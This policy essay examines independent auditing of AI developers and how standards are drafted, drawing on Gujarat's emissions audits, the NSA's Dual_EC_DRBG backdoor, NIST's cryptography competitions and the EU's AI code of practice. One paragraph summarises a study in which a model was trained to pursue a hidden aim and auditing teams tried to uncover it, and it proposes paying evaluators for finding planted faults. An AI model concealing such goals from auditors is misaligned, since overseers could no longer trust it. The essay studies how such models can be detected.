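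The shortage of evaluators is less serious than it sounds, because there are few developers too, and a public body could rotate a handful of evaluators among them. The harder problem is that an evaluator needs time to learn how a company works, as METR did at Anthropic. Duflo and colleagues anticipated this problem in financial auditing and suggested assigning auditors for longer than a year. But during long assignments, auditors can come to see things as their clients do.

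The central fund would be easier to copy. A government could charge developers a levy and use it to pay evaluators, regardless of their findings. Anthropic's draft bill would have let developers choose and pay their evaluators, much as Gujarat's factories chose and paid their auditors. Licensing evaluators, as the FRONTIER Act would require, is not enough by itself, since Gujarat's auditors were already certified when they reported false readings.

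Developers object that audits are expensive and slow. A levy based on revenue would protect small companies from the expense, but not from the delay. If an evaluation takes eight weeks and a competitor releases a new model every three months, the developer loses much of the time its model would have been ahead. Evaluators could start during training, although they would have to check that later changes hadn't made their results out of date. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss another approach, auditing the organisation that builds the models as well as each model. An auditor who already understands a company's testing and security would have less to do before each release.

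### How would anyone know that an auditor was right?

A second evaluator can easily repeat tests on a model sold to the public. For an unreleased model, the developer would have to keep the exact version tested and give the second evaluator access to it. To make the results comparable, the developer would also have to switch off the same safeguards and provide the same records of the model's reasoning.

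Paying auditors for accuracy is harder because it requires a correct answer to compare with theirs. The colleges in Gujarat could measure the smoke, but nobody can check an estimate of catastrophic risk by measurement.

Evaluators can be tested on planted faults instead. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and its training data succeeded. The fourth could only send the model questions, as a customer would, and failed. One model and four teams can't establish a general rule, and a planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one. Still, a public body could pay evaluators partly by how many planted faults they found, much as Gujarat paid auditors by how closely their results matched the colleges'.

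The result also supports giving auditors more access than a customer has. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* describes AVERI's proposed scale of assurance, which runs from limited to very high. Each higher level requires more access and a more comprehensive assessment. The scale would help readers distinguish a week of questions from an inspection of the whole company, even if both led to the same favourable conclusion.

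### Trade secrets

Giving outside testers more access to a model exposes more of its developer's secrets. Developers object partly for commercial reasons and partly for safety. Each outside laboratory with a copy of a powerful model is another place it could be stolen from, and a thief could remove its safeguards.

NIST promises to keep companies' software confidential and not to share it without written permission. Many makers of face recognition software have accepted those terms. Handing over a model would be a greater risk for a developer that spent billions of dollars training it, and the largest models need far more computing power than most evaluators have.

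Evaluators usually work on the developer's systems instead. This keeps the model safe, but it lets the developer see the tests, and the evaluators have to trust that they are using the right model. A secure facility that neither side controlled could protect both the model and the questions. Someone would have to pay for it, and the developer's engineers would probably still have to help set up the model.

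Secrecy about results is easier to limit. Before the test, an evaluator and a developer could agree on what the developer may remove from the report, such as training methods and instructions for causing harm, and leave the conclusions to the evaluator. An independent official with access to the full report could settle disputes. The developer would give up its veto before it knew the result, as companies do when they send software to NIST. But a developer that expected a bad result could still refuse the test unless the law or its customers required it.

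## What has kept the drafting of rules honest?

An independent tester can't make up for a bad rule. If a standard has a weakness, every honestly run test will pass products that share it. This happened in cryptography, the mathematics of keeping data secret, when NIST adopted a flawed standard in 2006. NIST withdrew part of it after a scandal, and then changed how it writes standards.

### A random number generator from the NSA

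Computers make secret keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can read messages encrypted with those keys. NIST's 2006 standard offered four ways to generate random numbers. One, called Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government.

The generator keeps a secret number and uses two public constants, P and Q. In each round it multiplies the secret number by Q to get its output, and by P to get the next secret number. Suppose Q is 7, P is 21 and the secret number is 5. The output is 5 × 7 = 35, and the next secret number is 5 × 21 = 105. Someone who knows that P is three times Q can multiply the output by 3, get 105, and predict every later output.

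With ordinary numbers, anybody could find the 3 by dividing 21 by 7. The real constants are points on a mathematical curve, where multiplying is easy but reversing it would take today's computers far too long. In practice, only someone who used the link to choose the constants would know it. The real generator also dropped a small piece of each output, but an attacker could recover it with only about 65,000 guesses.

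*Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (Kelsey, 2015) explains how the algorithm got into the standard. Kelsey, one of the standard's authors at NIST, said that people had pointed out the possible back door and a slight bias in the output during drafting. NIST's standards already described a way to choose constants like the algorithm's and prove that nobody knew a link between them, but apparently nobody had ever used it.

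He blamed NIST's dependence on the NSA for expertise that NIST lacked, and an editing group that ignored or played down outside comments. The algorithm also had a champion on a parallel industry committee, and there was pressure to let existing products comply. NIST's records were so poor that its staff later struggled to reconstruct what had happened.

In 2007 two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed publicly how the back door could work. NIST kept the algorithm and didn't advise people to stop using it until September 2013, after news reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor.

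### How strong is the evidence against the NSA?

NIST confirms that the NSA supplied the algorithm and helped write the standard. Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014) reported that the leaked documents suggested deliberate sabotage. According to Benton's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards*, the documents also said that the NSA "became the sole editor" of the standard. Nobody has published the number linking the constants, so there is no conclusive proof. The case for sabotage is still strong, because the NSA had the opportunity, an obvious motive and, according to its own papers, the intention.

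Ron Rivest, a cryptographer who reviewed the affair for NIST, thought few people may have used the algorithm. He expected the damage to NIST's credibility to be worse than the direct harm, the security news site Threatpost reported. The direct harm later proved more serious than it had looked, because a weakness that one party puts into a standard can also be used by another. In 2015 Juniper Networks, which used the algorithm in its firewalls, discovered unauthorised code in its software. Researchers found that someone had replaced Juniper's version of Q in 2012, which would have let the intruder decrypt customers' traffic.

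### What NIST changed

NIST (2014) removed the algorithm from its draft revision that April, citing its own evaluation and the public's loss of confidence. The final text, *Recommendation for Random Number Generation Using Deterministic Random Bit Generators* (Barker and Kelsey, 2015), followed 14 months later. Kelsey described several changes to the way NIST writes standards:

- It would list every co-author. The original standard had mentioned NSA staff only in the acknowledgements.
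- It would publish all formal comments and answer each one in public.
- It would consider NSA algorithms only after outsiders had analysed them.
- It would keep drafts, notes and internal analyses, so that someone could later trace a decision.

In *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), NIST's outside advisers, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, urged the agency to hire more cryptographers, hold open competitions where appropriate, and make sure it could reject the NSA's advice. NIST noted at the time that the law still required it to consult the NSA.

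Kelsey thought the procedural changes were mostly "not enough" to stop another such case. He put more faith in NIST having its own experts and a different working culture. This fits the history, since outsiders had spotted the flaw but the people running the process lacked the knowledge or the will to act on it. Publishing the outsiders' comments would have embarrassed NIST sooner without supplying the missing expertise.

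### Competitions in which everyone attacks

NIST already had a better model. In 1997 it had invited cryptographers worldwide to propose a new encryption standard. Designers had to explain their choices and publish their algorithms, which anyone could try to break. NIST accepted 15 candidates, held public conferences, and published its reasons for choosing five finalists and then a winner. IBM had a finalist, but NIST chose a design by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001.

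Magenta, Deutsche Telekom's entry, was among the early failures. Cryptographers in the audience found an attack while its designers were presenting it. Rivals had every reason to look for faults in each other's entries, including those from large companies.

NIST used the same approach from 2016 to choose post-quantum algorithms, designed to resist attack by future quantum computers. In early 2022 Ward Beullens broke Rainbow, a finalist for digital signatures, in a weekend on a laptop. That summer two researchers in Belgium broke SIKE, whose designers included Microsoft and Amazon employees. The attack on SIKE took an hour on a laptop, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

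The same report describes an AI model's attack on HAWK, a signature scheme competing in a newer NIST contest. HAWK had survived two years of expert review before Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The attack cut the expected work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic told the designers in June and published the result in July, and so helped to improve a standard without writing any of it.

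Open attack works well in cryptography partly because a successful attack is easy to confirm. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone can run the code against the weaker version of HAWK and see whether it recovers the key. Anthropic's other main result, a faster attack on a reduced version of AES, was harder to check. Claude found the attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was right.

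An algorithm that survives such a contest may still be unsafe, because survival shows only that many capable people with a motive to find a fault haven't yet found one. Rainbow had been public for about 17 years before Beullens broke it, and SIKE was broken only weeks after NIST kept it for further study.

### What the December 2026 statement adds

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods.

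This proves very little about the post-quantum standards. The claim is only that one set of weaknesses does not apply to them, and outsiders can't check it. The companies had good reason to keep the methods secret, since publishing them could help attackers, but an open competition is persuasive because outsiders can check the work.

Anthropic did publish a separate result that is more informative and less comforting, a quantum attack on the type of mathematical structure behind two of the standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a group of outside cryptographers, examined the attack in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The group found it hopelessly impractical at present, because even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, a number with 302 digits, would fall far short of what it needs. But they expected the attack to improve and did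 not know whether improvements would ever threaten the standards in use.

The group still recommended moving to the new standards because existing systems are easier for a quantum computer to break. It also asked AI companies to report what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had put in. A failed attack is evidence of strength only if readers know how hard the attacker tried, and the joint statement doesn't include that information.

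### Could outsiders attack a draft AI standard?

A critic could test a draft standard by building a system that satisfies every clause and is still useless or harmful. The recruitment tool that rejected every applicant and was 95% accurate would be such a counterexample to a standard that asked only for accuracy. A clause about "appropriate" accuracy can't be broken by recovering a key, as a cryptographic scheme can, but a standards body could still publish its drafts early and pay for counterexamples, much as Microsoft offered a $50,000 prize for breaking a small version of SIKE.

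This would catch faulty tests and loopholes, but it wouldn't settle how much discrimination the public should tolerate, because that isn't a technical question. For such disputes, governments have tried to control who can influence the people writing the rules.

### Keeping the industry away from officials

The strictest such rule is Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, which has been in force since 2005 and obliges governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's interests. Guidelines from 2008 advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary to regulate them, and to hold those meetings openly.

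The rule has changed practice unevenly. By 2016 the convention had bound the EU for more than a decade. That year Emily O'Reilly, then European Ombudsman, criticised the European Commission because only its health department routinely published its meetings with tobacco lobbyists.

Article 5.3 also did not remove the cigarette test that industry scientists had helped ISO write. Dutch campaigners argued that EU law breached the article by relying on ISO's methods. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the article does not forbid all industry participation, and that the companies' role in writing the methods did not invalidate the law. The WHO's laboratory network has offered regulators a more practical remedy by developing test methods without the industry.

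A ban on contact between officials and developers would suit AI badly, because officials need information that only developers hold. The tobacco guidelines are also based on the premise that the industry's interests can never be reconciled with public health, whereas many AI products are useful. Publishing records of meetings and funding public laboratories that can develop their own tests would be easier practices to copy.

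### Votes, grants and public records

In 2022 the EU changed who may vote on harmonised standards. The reform mainly targeted ETSI, the telecommunications standards body, whose member companies vote directly. The Commission had complained that some multinationals held more votes there than organisations representing whole groups of stakeholders. Since July 2023, only national standards bodies can take the main decisions on these standards, including whether to accept a Commission request and whether to adopt the text.

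The reform closed a gap at ETSI but did little for AI standards, because national bodies already held the votes at CEN and CENELEC, and much of the influence comes before any vote.

Paying public-interest groups to attend has had a more visible effect on AI standards. The EU's grants to the four organisations with a right to take part total about €4.2 million a year. According to the European Commission, the consumer body ANEC has experts in every AI working group, and the trade unions lead the task group on inclusiveness. The small-business organisation chairs the group responsible for the standards on risk and quality management. The environmental organisation mostly just follows the work.

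Grants have therefore helped the organisations attend meetings and gain some control over them. It is harder to tell whether the grants have led to changes in any text, because the drafts and minutes are confidential. The organisations still complain about slow procedures, high costs and weak access at national level. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has proposed a permanent hub to support civil society groups, which would help those that can't afford a full-time standards expert.

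Records of who proposed which text would let readers check such claims. In Hawaii, published testimony let readers trace one of Google's phrases into the final law. In Europe, 31 national standards bodies (91.2% of the total) have online platforms where the public can comment on drafts, according to CEN. That makes commenting easier, but it doesn't show which comments were adopted.

Knowing who wrote a proposal can change the outcome. After the Dual_EC affair, the NSA openly proposed two encryption algorithms, Simon and Speck, to an ISO committee. Delegates from several allied countries asked the NSA to explain the designs further and did not trust its answers, and in 2018 the committee rejected both. Nobody had found a back door in either algorithm, so the delegates may have turned down sound designs. But they could take the source into account, which many readers of NIST's 2006 standard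 could not. Accidental disclosure can also work, as when a leak led Anthropic to promise to revise its federal bill.

### A code written by independent experts

The EU put independent experts, rather than companies, in charge of drafting its code of practice on general-purpose AI. The AI Office appointed 13 of them, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final text in July 2025. Nearly 400 organisations could comment.

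Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, written with the German group LobbyControl before the final text appeared, argued that developers still had an unfair advantage. Companies whose models the code would cover had special workshops with the lead authors. Other participants mostly attended large online meetings, where they submitted questions in advance and could not unmute themselves. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, and one participant said officials told them only minor changes were still possible.

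The investigation also found that consultants helping the AI Office run the process had business ties to developers. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a political problem. The Commission had not answered the campaigners' questions by the time they published.

Google, however, had complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed developers. In its published plan, the AI Office justified the workshops by saying that developers were the code's main audience, and it promised to share the minutes with everyone. Participants told the campaigners that they never received them. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Act did not require the office to include civil society at all.

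Because the drafts are public, readers can see what changed:

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Developers must assess it | Optional, unless foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities | Developers must consider it, but it is not one of the four risks that all must assess |
| Copyright in datasets obtained from others | Due diligence | "Reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information | No separate measure |
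| Outputs that infringe copyright | Ban on infringing uses | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk | Safeguards to prevent such outputs, and a ban in the terms of use |

Google and Microsoft had asked, in identical wording, for discrimination to become optional. The third draft made that change, which is good evidence of influence but not proof. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to a model's most advanced capabilities, so the drafters may have narrowed the list on legal grounds. But the same definition mentions harm to fundamental rights, so the Act did not oblige them to move discrimination.

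Independent authorship made some difference to the final code, which retained external evaluation of the most advanced models despite companies' resistance and strengthened the third draft's wording on infringing outputs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code but Meta refused, so the authors had not given every company what it wanted. The public also knew who the authors were, which was not true of JTC 21's members.

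The experts were independent, but they still needed the companies' consent. A voluntary code is worth little if no developer signs it, and a civil society participant told the campaigners that the experts had to concede "enough to get them to sign". The AI Act gave the Commission some leverage by letting it impose common rules if the code was late or inadequate. The threat would have been stronger if the Commission had had such rules ready.

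### Should the Commission write the standards itself?

Karen Yeung, a law professor, and Patricia Shaw, a consultant, want the European Commission to use its power to write rules more often. Their proposal appears in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. Standards bodies would stay in charge where the main aim is to make products work together or to provide minimum levels of health and safety. The Commission would oversee the drafting of common specifications where a company's interests conflict with those of the people its product affects, or where the subject is politically disputed.

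Under this division, CEN and CENELEC would still set a file format for exchanging test results. The Commission would decide how much discrimination to allow in a recruitment tool, because an applicant and an employer may want different answers and engineers have no special authority to choose between them. In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), the European consumer organisation BEUC similarly proposed barring the EU from using standards to define fundamental rights.

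There are serious objections to using common specifications. The Commission told the Ombudsman that the existing process reflects the state of the art and the agreement of industry and society. It preferred to fill gaps with guidance, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved deficient. Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) warned in *Common Specifications* that the procedure for drafting them is unclear and that using them without safeguards could undermine the European standards system. If companies expected the Commission to overrule a standards committee, they might stop sending their best engineers to it.

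Many AI standards also mix the two kinds of question. The choice between accuracy and recall for a recruitment tool is partly a statistical question and partly a decision about who should bear the harm from mistakes. Yeung and Shaw accept that someone still has to work out the criteria for assigning a standard to one track or the other.

The European Commission would also face the pressures that shaped the code of practice, including lobbying by companies and, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, by the US government. Voters could hold a public body responsible, but being a public body didn't stop NIST from accepting the NSA's algorithm. Article 41 requires the Commission to consult the Act's advisory forum when it drafts common specifications, but not to publish successive drafts or to say who asked for each change and why the Commission accepted it.
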